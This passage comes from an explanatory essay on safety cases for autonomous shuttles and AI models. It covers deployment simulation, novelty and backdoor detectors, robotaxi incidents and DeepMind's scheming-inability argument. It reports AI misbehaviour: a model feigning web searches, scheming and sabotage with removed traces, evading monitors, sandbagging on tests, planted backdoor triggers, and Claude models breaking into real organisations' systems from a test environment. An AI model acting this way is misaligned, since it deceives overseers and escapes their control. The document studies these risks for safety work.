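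The results of Angell and colleagues also show that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, another small model, rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised that probability from about one in a million to 19%.

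Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request almost certainly appeared in both sets. This is a fair test of forecasting from a sample to the rest of the same population, but it gives little evidence about requests of a new kind.

### Tests drawn from real usage

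A developer that already has a model in use can take its test prompts from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to test their predictions.

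The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on test prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused trouble in the past were correct 54% of the time.

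The simulation did less well against the much simpler forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, where the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. It was more accurate mainly where rates had changed substantially, in 8 of 11 categories. A warning is most useful in those cases, but a developer doesn't know in advance which they will be.

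The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the change in what users were asking would have put the predictions off by a factor of at most about 2.5. So for these releases the weighting premise held fairly well, and the main problem was the simulation's fidelity.

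Real conversations also give a model few clues that it is being tested. A detector classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional test suites as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations, and the rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. Tools are harder to imitate, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. In an experiment with coding sessions from OpenAI employees, another model simulated the tools' responses. Once that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a GPT-5.4-based judge could no longer tell real sessions from simulated ones.

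This approach needs a way to recognise failures, though not a list of situations. Recognising them is fairly easy for a vehicle, because a crash can be identified whatever caused it. For a language model, the 20 categories are a list of failures, and detecting a kind of harm outside them depends on the audit. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. They describe this as limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common behaviour.

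OpenAI points out that simulating more traffic improves coverage. But a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses resolution as events become rare. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards. That would help with rare failures in the kinds of conversation that developers already suspect, but much less with failures in other kinds.

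Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for a useful rough estimate of common misbehaviour.

### When the profile changes

As with random driving, a sample of the shuttle's present scenarios can put an upper bound on its failure rate without a list of scenarios, but the bound applies to future operation only while the operational profile stays the same. Zhao and colleagues identify changes in the profile over time, such as new roads and roadworks, as an open problem.

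Suppose that next year a share *s* of the shuttle's scenarios will be of kinds that do not occur today, while the rest will be like this year's. If the shuttle fails at rate *f* in the familiar scenarios and *g* in the new ones, its overall failure rate will be:

(1 − *s*)*f* + *s g*

This year's record limits *f* but not *s*, and it contains no information about *g* because none of the new scenarios has happened yet. If *s* is 0.1% and *g* is 5%, the new scenarios add 0.00005, as much as the unlisted scenarios did in the earlier example. A larger sample reduces the missing mass of today's traffic, but it can't reduce *s*.

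For ordinary updates, it is reasonable to use past changes as a guide to future ones. Changes in what users asked had only a modest effect across several GPT-5 releases, and may do so again. Such extrapolation is better than having no evidence, but it assumes that the next change will resemble the previous ones, and more data from before the change cannot confirm that. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do. If OpenAI gave a chat model the power to make payments, old conversations would contain hardly any requests to make one.

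Some knowledge about *s* and *g* can come from outside the record. The shuttle's operator knows when the schools close and where the council plans roadworks, and can test the shuttle in those conditions beforehand. Lists of scenarios are useful for this because the engineers have to imagine situations they cannot yet sample. The list can again be incomplete, so the operator also needs to limit the harm if the assumption is wrong.

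Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues on doing this through staged deployment, in which a company adds vehicles gradually and uses each stage's safe operation to justify the next. Suppose each shuttle meets 1,000 scenarios in the new conditions before anyone reviews the results, and fails in one of them on average. A company that starts with 100 shuttles can expect about 100 failures before the review, while a company that starts with one shuttle can expect about one.

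## Detecting situations nobody listed

Besides introducing vehicles in stages, a company could limit the harm from new situations by building vehicles that detect when a situation is unfamiliar and then slow down or stop. To handle the fallen crate without its engineers having thought of it, the shuttle would need a detector that flags the scene as unlike the training data and a fallback that works whatever the object is.

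In the formula for the failure probability per scenario, this lowers *f*₀, the failure rate in unlisted scenarios. Those scenarios contributed 0.00005 in the earlier example. If the detector caught 95% of the cases in which the shuttle would otherwise fail, and the fallback always worked, the contribution would drop to 0.0000025 without a single new entry on the list. The argument has four premises:

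1. Detectability: a detector can tell unfamiliar situations from familiar ones.
2. Visibility: the dangerous situations are among those that look unfamiliar.
3. Timeliness: the alarm comes early enough to act on.
4. Fallback: the system has a safe state and can reach it.

### How detectors score novelty

Researchers call inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source than the training data. Most OOD detectors reduce each input to one number and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways of calculating the number.

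A distance score uses features, the numbers a trained network computes from an image just before it picks a label. Engineers record the average features of each class, such as cars or cyclists, and measure how far a new image lies from the nearest average. A confidence score uses the probabilities the network gives its labels. An image whose top label is "car" at 98% counts as familiar, while one whose top label is "car" at 40% looks suspicious. A density score comes from a separate model that estimates how probable an input is among the training data.

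Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from somewhere new. A network learns the features that separate its own classes and has no reason to learn others. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the distance score had an AUROC of only 0.537. (AUROC is the chance that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.)

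A classifier's confidence measures how certain it is about which label is right, not how familiar the input is. A familiar photograph with two objects in it can get a low confidence score, while a strange one can get a high score. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, this also accepted more than 60% of the novel ones. For a language model that classifies how two sentences relate, the same method accepted over 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets, hardly better than flagging examples at random.

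The problem with using density to detect novelty appears even in one dimension. Suppose familiar readings cluster around 0 and novel ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings gives 2 and −2 the same low density, so both look equally suspicious. But the novel source is about seven times as likely as the familiar one to produce a 2, and about 400 times less likely to produce a −2. Nobody can work out this difference from the familiar data alone. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, detection improved steadily as they made the density model fit the familiar data worse.

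### Training on "anything else"

One remedy, showing the network some unfamiliar things during training, may work only for things similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which were closer to the classes it knew. A shuttle trained this way on crates and mattresses might detect only similar objects. Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a field where the unfamiliar things are different each time.

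Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of the novel datasets but reduced accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10%, which makes it a poor choice for a vehicle that has to drive in drizzle. Larger networks with more varied training do better. But even a classifier trained on novel images, using the features of the largest network tested, fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on a hard dataset, and no detector that relies on the same features can beat that.

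Theorists have asked when detection is possible. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems, but find that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. The basic difficulty is that any useful detector accepts some inputs, so it misses any novel input that falls among them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which, roughly, lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case instead of requiring one amount that is enough for all of them.

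That is encouraging for research but less so for a safety case, because the engineers don't know which case they are in and so can't tell when they have enough data. As with estimates of the missing mass, a guarantee depends on an assumption about the unseen part of the world.

### Novelty and error

A detector can recognize every novel input and still miss inputs that the network gets wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these errors from inputs that are unlike the training data. In the paper's example, a network classifies 94% of ordinary test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 80%, 55% and 38% as the brightness increases in three steps. There's no obvious step at which the images become novel, and a detector that rejected every image at the first step would reject mostly correct answers.

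Errors on familiar inputs are a bigger worry. Guérin and colleagues simulated a flawless novelty detector on 27 datasets with two networks each. The tests most favourable to the detector used kinds of objects that the network had never seen and was bound to get wrong. Even then, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse when the novelty was a change in conditions or a deliberate attack.

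The share depends on how much of the data is novel, and it could be far worse on a real road. Suppose the shuttle's camera software misclassifies 1% of familiar objects and every novel one, and one object in 1,000 is novel. A perfect novelty detector would catch only about one error in 11. Some of the errors it missed would do harm, though many would not, because the camera takes another picture a moment later.

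The lorry carrying traffic lights is one such case, because the network may label the lights with high confidence. Waymo's trouble with school buses didn't depend on anything unfamiliar either.

Guérin and colleagues want researchers to judge detectors by how many errors they catch, and found that the best detector of novelty is not always the best detector of errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, makes the same distinction. Catching errors is the right target, but measuring it requires examples with known correct answers, which don't exist for situations nobody has thought of.

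### What false alarms cost

Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a dangerous novelty. The detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of all other situations. Over a million situations, the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous novelty | 95 | 5 |
| Anything else | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is justified. A shuttle that meets 1,000 situations a day would stop unnecessarily about ten times a day, and for a good reason once every ten or eleven days. Passengers would complain, and the operator would want a higher threshold.

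If the scores of dangerous situations and of all others follow two bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.9975, much better than most of those above. For half the alarms to be justified, the engineers would need to cut the false-alarm rate to somewhat under 0.01%. At 0.01%, the detector would catch only about 60 of the 100 dangerous new situations.

False alarms are also a safety problem. Suppose one unnecessary stop in 10,000 leads to a collision, perhaps because the car behind is too close. The 9,999 false alarms would then cause about one collision per million situations, which is all that a one-in-a-million risk limit allows. A milder response, such as slowing from 40 to 25 km/h, would make each false alarm less dangerous but would also give less protection when there is a real crate.

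Many false alarms are unusual but harmless events, like the brass band. Accountants have the same problem when they search ledgers for fraud. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), five detectors ranked the entries in a public ledger by how unusual they were. For each detector, at least 96 of the top 100 were normal entries in rarely used accounts, such as rent and wages.

### Unusual causes inside a model

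Some researchers look for unusual causes of an AI model's output instead of unusual inputs. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the alignment theory group ARC, explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Usually it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but one day it predicts the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The prediction looks normal, but the computation behind it should be different, and a mechanistic anomaly detector is meant to flag the difference.

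This could help with the visibility premise, since an ordinary-looking input can still trigger unusual processing. ARC hopes it would also catch a model that behaved well in training for strategic reasons and became harmful in use. But harmless changes can alter the computation too. If a guard protects the diamond in a way that wasn't in the examples, the picture of the diamond has a new cause even though the diamond is safe.

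Early tests gave mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with correct answers, then tested them on hard questions with both sets of names. Among detectors without prior access to the test data, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B.

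Results were often close to perfect on arithmetic, but averaged only 0.53 for Llama on judging the sentiment of a text. Combining detectors might not help, because most of those based on the model's internal activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

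Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) report much stronger results with a different method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many slight random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its performance on a small set of trusted examples and on the output being checked. If the output relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, performance on both should rise and fall together. If a hidden trigger caused the output, the two should vary more or less independently.

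They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model's trainer plants and a trigger sets off. The table compares the method's AUROC at the end of training with that of the best of four older detectors, all of which use activations.

| Planted trigger | Best older detector | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The same tag (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.976 | 0.992 |
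| A biography implying the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A trigger trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer result is impressive because nothing in such a prompt looks odd. But an AUROC of 0.98 is less reassuring when the events to be detected are rare. With the same two bell curves, such a detector catches about 72% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 21% at a rate of 0.01%.

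The method also needs more computation than the older ones, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a less computationally demanding detector first and using theirs to confirm its alarms. It also needs examples in which people trust both the model's answer and how the model reached it. Such trust is hard to establish when a model may be behaving well for the wrong reasons, although the method still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

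### Detectors and their own lists

Researchers use planted backdoors because models that turn deceptive on their own are not readily available. Nearly every test of a detector has the same problem, since somebody has to choose the anomalies. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adapts its anomalies from the nine mechanisms in an existing benchmark, such as random noise in the readings of a system's state. A detector that catches all nine may still miss an anomaly of another kind. The shuttle's engineers no longer need a complete list of scenarios to run the detector, but their figure of 95% comes from a list of anomalies, and it applies to the crate only if those anomalies represent it.

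The engineers could avoid this problem by testing the detector on natural novelties. They would freeze the detector, record fresh traffic, have people pick out the scenarios that fit no known class, and check whether the detector flagged them. If it flagged ten out of ten, they could say with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 74% of such cases. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 95%, they would need it to flag 59 out of 59. If one scenario in 1,000 is novel, they would have to record about 59,000 scenarios to find that many. If they count only dangerous novelties, and one scenario in 10,000 is a dangerous novelty, they would need about 590,000. Even that is far fewer than the three million failure-free scenarios needed to show directly that the failure rate is at most one in a million. The result would apply only to the kinds of novelty that today's traffic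 produces.

### The Cruise crash

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late or leads to the wrong response. Both happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A person driving a Nissan hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

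| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but the taxi's software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; braking now would avoid any contact |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
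| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The alarm came about half a second too late to prevent the impact. Still, two of the software's responses support the idea of reacting to the unfamiliar. It had trouble tracking the pedestrian but braked anyway because something was in the road ahead. Later, a wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion. The software detected that the car was not moving properly and stopped it without identifying the cause. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

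The fallback caused the most avoidable harm. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, explains that after a collision the software chose between pulling over and staying put, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here it mistook the collision for a side impact and chose to pull over. The fallback relied on a short list of collision types and on classifying the collision correctly, moments after the software had lost track of a person. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said that with its new software the taxi would have stayed where it was.

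Engineers call the state the taxi was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry's definition requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the risk isn't minimal. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. Cruise's staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over.

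### The San Francisco power cut

Stopping and asking for help caused problems in the same city two years later, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers, and that videos showed Waymo taxis standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

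Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. Its vehicles treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some responses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

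The fallback worked for one car at a time but not for a whole fleet at once. Suppose 20 operators can each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On a normal day they get 300 requests an hour and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait half an hour at a junction. A test with a single dark traffic light would not reveal this, however often the engineers repeated it.

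In 2024, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if an earthquake or similar disaster cut communications or the power to traffic signals. After the San Francisco outage, Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

As the blackout went on, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo also planned a software update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". If that means fewer requests for confirmation, the update makes the same trade-off as raising a detector's threshold. Fewer cars would get stuck for no reason, but people would have fewer chances to catch a wrong decision.

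### Stopping an AI agent halfway

A stopped car is in a fairly well-defined state, but the effect of stopping an AI agent during a multi-step task depends on which step it has reached. In its discussion of anomaly detection, ARC acknowledges that shutting a system down after an alarm may be inadequate in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

The same problem can arise on a smaller scale. Suppose the dental practice's model moves an appointment by cancelling the old one and then creating a new one. If a detector halts it between the two steps, the patient has no appointment and nobody has told them. The engineers can fix this by reversing the order, so that an interruption leaves the patient with two appointments, which a receptionist can sort out. They could also have the software make both changes together at the end of the task, or keep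 a record that lets staff undo a half-finished task.

These remedies work because the model has only three commands, so the engineers can check every point at which it might stop. A general-purpose agent might be halfway through moving a company's database when the alarm goes off, with some customers' records in the old system and some in the new. Carrying on might corrupt the remaining records, stopping might leave the company unable to take orders, and undoing the work could delete orders that came in during the move. The agent or its supervisor has to understand the situation to choose well, which is difficult because the alarm went off in response to an unfamiliar situation.

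Handing over to a person is often the best option, but it can fail as it did in San Francisco. If a popular website changes its layout overnight, thousands of agents may raise an alarm at once and have to wait for the people who are supposed to help them. Developers can reduce the damage by having agents save their work often and leave irreversible steps, such as sending a payment, until the end. But a task with two irreversible steps, such as paying a supplier and then emailing the customer a delivery date, always has a point when only the first is done.

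## Arguing from what a system cannot do

A shuttle with a working speed limiter set at 25 km/h will not drive into anyone at 60 km/h. That holds on any street and for any obstacle, including those the engineers haven't listed, and the shuttle doesn't have to detect that anything is unusual.

An inability argument applies the same reasoning to an AI model. If a serious harm requires some capability, and the model lacks it even when testers do their best to draw it out, then no scenario leads to that harm. The developer also doesn't have to show that the model would not try to cause harm. In the version Buhl and colleagues sketch, the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

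The engineers know why the shuttle can't go faster, because they fitted the limiter and can inspect it. The dental practice's calendar software is a limiter of the same sort, since it has no command for transferring money. An inability argument instead concerns what the model itself can do, and developers have to infer that from the tasks it fails. The inference has five premises:

1. Necessity: the harm requires the capability.
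2. Measurement: the tests measure that capability.
3. Elicitation: the testers got close to the best performance the model can give.
4. Effort: the model did not underperform on purpose.
5. Duration: neither the model nor its successors will gain the capability before the next test.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a detailed argument of this kind. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. A team from outside the company examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

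DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is basic situational awareness, which means it knows facts about itself and its surroundings, can use them, and looks for more. The other is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as good as those employees at avoiding notice.

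The second branch is that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. DeepMind tested stealth with five tasks and situational awareness with eleven. The table shows the stealth tasks and how much the reviewers thought each contributed.

| What the model has to do | Value as evidence that it lacks stealth |
|---|---|
| Exploit an opportunity for sabotage, then remove the traces | Among the two strongest |
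| Phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it | Among the two strongest |
| Break rules strategically over a long task | Limited, since a poor planner would also fail |
| Get around a pattern of oversight | Weak evidence against the claim |
| Steer a person towards a bad decision | Weak evidence against the claim |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the first two tasks. On the last task, current models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The models mostly failed the situational-awareness tasks. DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for immediate successors within four months.

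The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. They could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when deciding to deploy the model or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and found it unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses.

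### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the need for stealth

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth, and found two clear ones. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, somebody with access to an important system made one change without trying to hide it, and the usual checks did not stop it.

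Both events were accidents, so they don't directly show what a saboteur could do. But a saboteur could make the same change and call it a mistake. They would need to avoid suspicion only until the update went out, because catching them afterward would not restart the computers.

How much the examples weaken the argument depends on what "severe" means, which DeepMind's paper does not define. The reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's outage exceeds the financial threshold, while Knight Capital's loss is less than half of it. Another DeepMind paper describes severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and an outage that engineers can repair within days or weeks may not qualify. Harm on that scale would probably take more steps and time, so it is more plausible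 that a system would need stealth to cause it. But if DeepMind used that definition, it would need a separate argument about billion-dollar outages.

The case labels its evidence on human oversight "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short comparison of models with employees. DeepMind itself lists reasons to doubt the comparison. Models work faster than people, may have more opportunities to cause harm, and can produce more code than anyone has time to check. A company also has a financial incentive to supervise models less closely.

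### What the failed tests supported

For each result, the reviewers asked whether it would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. This is the same idea as Kaur's likelihood ratio, but the reviewers gave their verdicts in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth in the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. For situational awareness, they also found moderate support for the claim about the tasks and weak support for the claim about deployment.

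One reason is that the eleven awareness tests are much alike. In nine of them, the model has to realise that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers estimate that there are about three truly different tests. A model could also fail the nine similar tests because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, even if it understands its situation.

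A larger problem is that the tests mainly examined the model on its own. A company's engineers normally surround a model with other software, which assembles its instructions, stores notes between sessions and connects it to tools. If an employee pastes a description of the company's network into the instructions, the model no longer has to discover it. A series of steps that each look innocent may also together do something that no monitor flags. The surrounding software can therefore supply part of what the model lacks, so a model that fails the tests might still be dangerous in use.

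Testing the whole system would help, and so would making a narrower claim. The tests support reasonably well the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot reliably remove the traces of sabotage in this environment, but that claim is much less useful than a broader one to someone deciding whether to let the model work on the company's code.

### Lists of tasks and lists of paths

An inability argument does not need a list of scenarios, but it does need a list of tasks that stand in for the capability and a list of paths by which the model could do harm.

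In a template for arguments about hacking that Goemans and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer identifies ways a model could increase the risk of cyberattacks, derives proxy tasks from them, and tests the model on those tasks. If the developer overlooks a type of attack, no task represents it. DeepMind's argument is more ambitious, because it claims that every path to severe harm by scheming requires the same two abilities. If that were true, nobody would have to list the paths. But defending the claim still requires looking for paths that avoid the two abilities, and finding none proves little unless the search was thorough.

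Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) openly states the completeness premise, applied to threats instead of scenarios. The seventh of the eight numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

Barrett and colleagues found several paths that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a safety researcher sets up a test environment with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access, and the model copies out passwords and code. The model needs skill at hacking and long-term planning, but the other two abilities are merely helpful. Three months after the review, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment, or while working with one, and had broken into the systems of three real organisations.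 These incidents did not cause severe harm as the reviewers define it, but they show that the first steps of such a path are realistic.

In another path, a coding assistant changes the settings of a cloud service. The change passes the automated checks, a reviewer approves it, and an ordinary rise in traffic then sets off a chain of failures that takes down payment processors, airlines and hospitals. Even an aligned model could cause this if it can write code and occasionally gets it wrong. No inability argument can rule this out, because the company uses the model to write code.

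The shuttle's speed limiter has the same weakness. It rules out high-speed collisions in every scenario, but the shuttle could still trap a passenger in its doors or block a fire engine. If high-speed collisions made up 70% of the risk, the limiter would remove that 70% without anyone having to list scenarios, and the engineers would have to deal with the other 30% another way. The limiter can still be very useful, as long as the engineers claim only the 70% reduction in the safety case.

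### Getting the best out of a model

A model's score depends on the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the software that organises its work. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers obtain and the best the model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test run by ARC Prize (not the alignment group ARC), and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If a safety case had set its limit for a dangerous capability at 80%, the model would have been under the limit on the first setup and over it on the second.

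Testers therefore learn only a lower bound on what a model can do. DeepMind acknowledges this about its own results and says better supporting software could raise them. Angell and colleagues showed through repeated sampling that the number of attempts also affects the results.

Suppose a model succeeds at an act of sabotage in 0.5% of attempts. Testers who run the task 50 times have a 78% chance of seeing no successes. A model deployed in a company might have 1,000 opportunities, and if nobody noticed its failures, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. But failed attempts usually risk exposing the model. If each attempt also had a 5% chance of exposing it, the model would succeed before being caught only about 9% of the time (0.5 divided by 5.5). A low success rate is therefore much more reassuring when overseers reliably notice failed attempts, so the inability argument depends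 partly on how good the oversight is.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to deal with than a poor test setup, because better instructions may not help. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind took no measures against it and gave no argument for ruling it out. They add that a model needs some situational awareness to see why it should fail a test of situational awareness, so treating a failure as genuine assumes part of what the test is meant to establish.

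Sandbagging also weakens DeepMind's case, which fails only if the model has both abilities and the tests missed them. Suppose there is a 10% chance, for each ability, that the tests missed it. If the two errors were independent, the chance of missing both would be 1%. But a model that underperforms on purpose would probably do so on both sets of tests. If this shared cause accounts for half of each 10%, the chance of missing both is just over 5%.

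There is direct evidence that models treat tests differently from real work, as the replays of the AISI incident suggested, but this does not show that they hide what they can do. Anthropic's August report still includes "diffuse sandbagging" among the threats, and separately claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from it. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

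Testers can also look for hidden abilities by briefly training a copy of the model on the task. If a handful of examples turns near-total failure into success, the model probably had the ability already. Testers can check their methods by taking a model that they know has the ability, training it to hide this, and seeing whether the methods reveal it. If the methods usually succeed, the real model's failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. This evidence is still indirect, because a model trained to hide an ability may be easier to expose than one that started hiding it by itself.

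### How long an inability lasts

When ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra reached the scores above. The test measures reasoning in unfamiliar environments, not dangerous skills directly. But these results show that people can't tell from a score near zero how long an inability will last, because a model that has almost learned a task can score zero, just like one that hasn't begun to learn it.

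The time people need for a task is a better scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take humans and then checks which ones a model can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months in the original results.

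At that pace, DeepMind's four-month period covers one doubling. A safety case meant to last a year has to allow for three, so if a dangerous task takes a skilled person 40 hours, the model must not yet be able to complete tasks that would take that person more than five hours. The margin in Buhl and colleagues' sketch also allows for limited further training.

Barrett and colleagues add that developers are working to remove the inability. A model that understands its situation is a better assistant, and planning and a sense of what other people believe are useful in almost any job, but the same skills make stealth easier. The researchers therefore want a safety case to state which observations would invalidate it, such as a jump in test results, a software change or a new group of users. DeepMind's four-month limit is informal and has no such conditions.

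A test also stops measuring improvement once models solve nearly all of its tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the capabilities it tracks are getting harder to measure.

### Claims developers still made in late 2026

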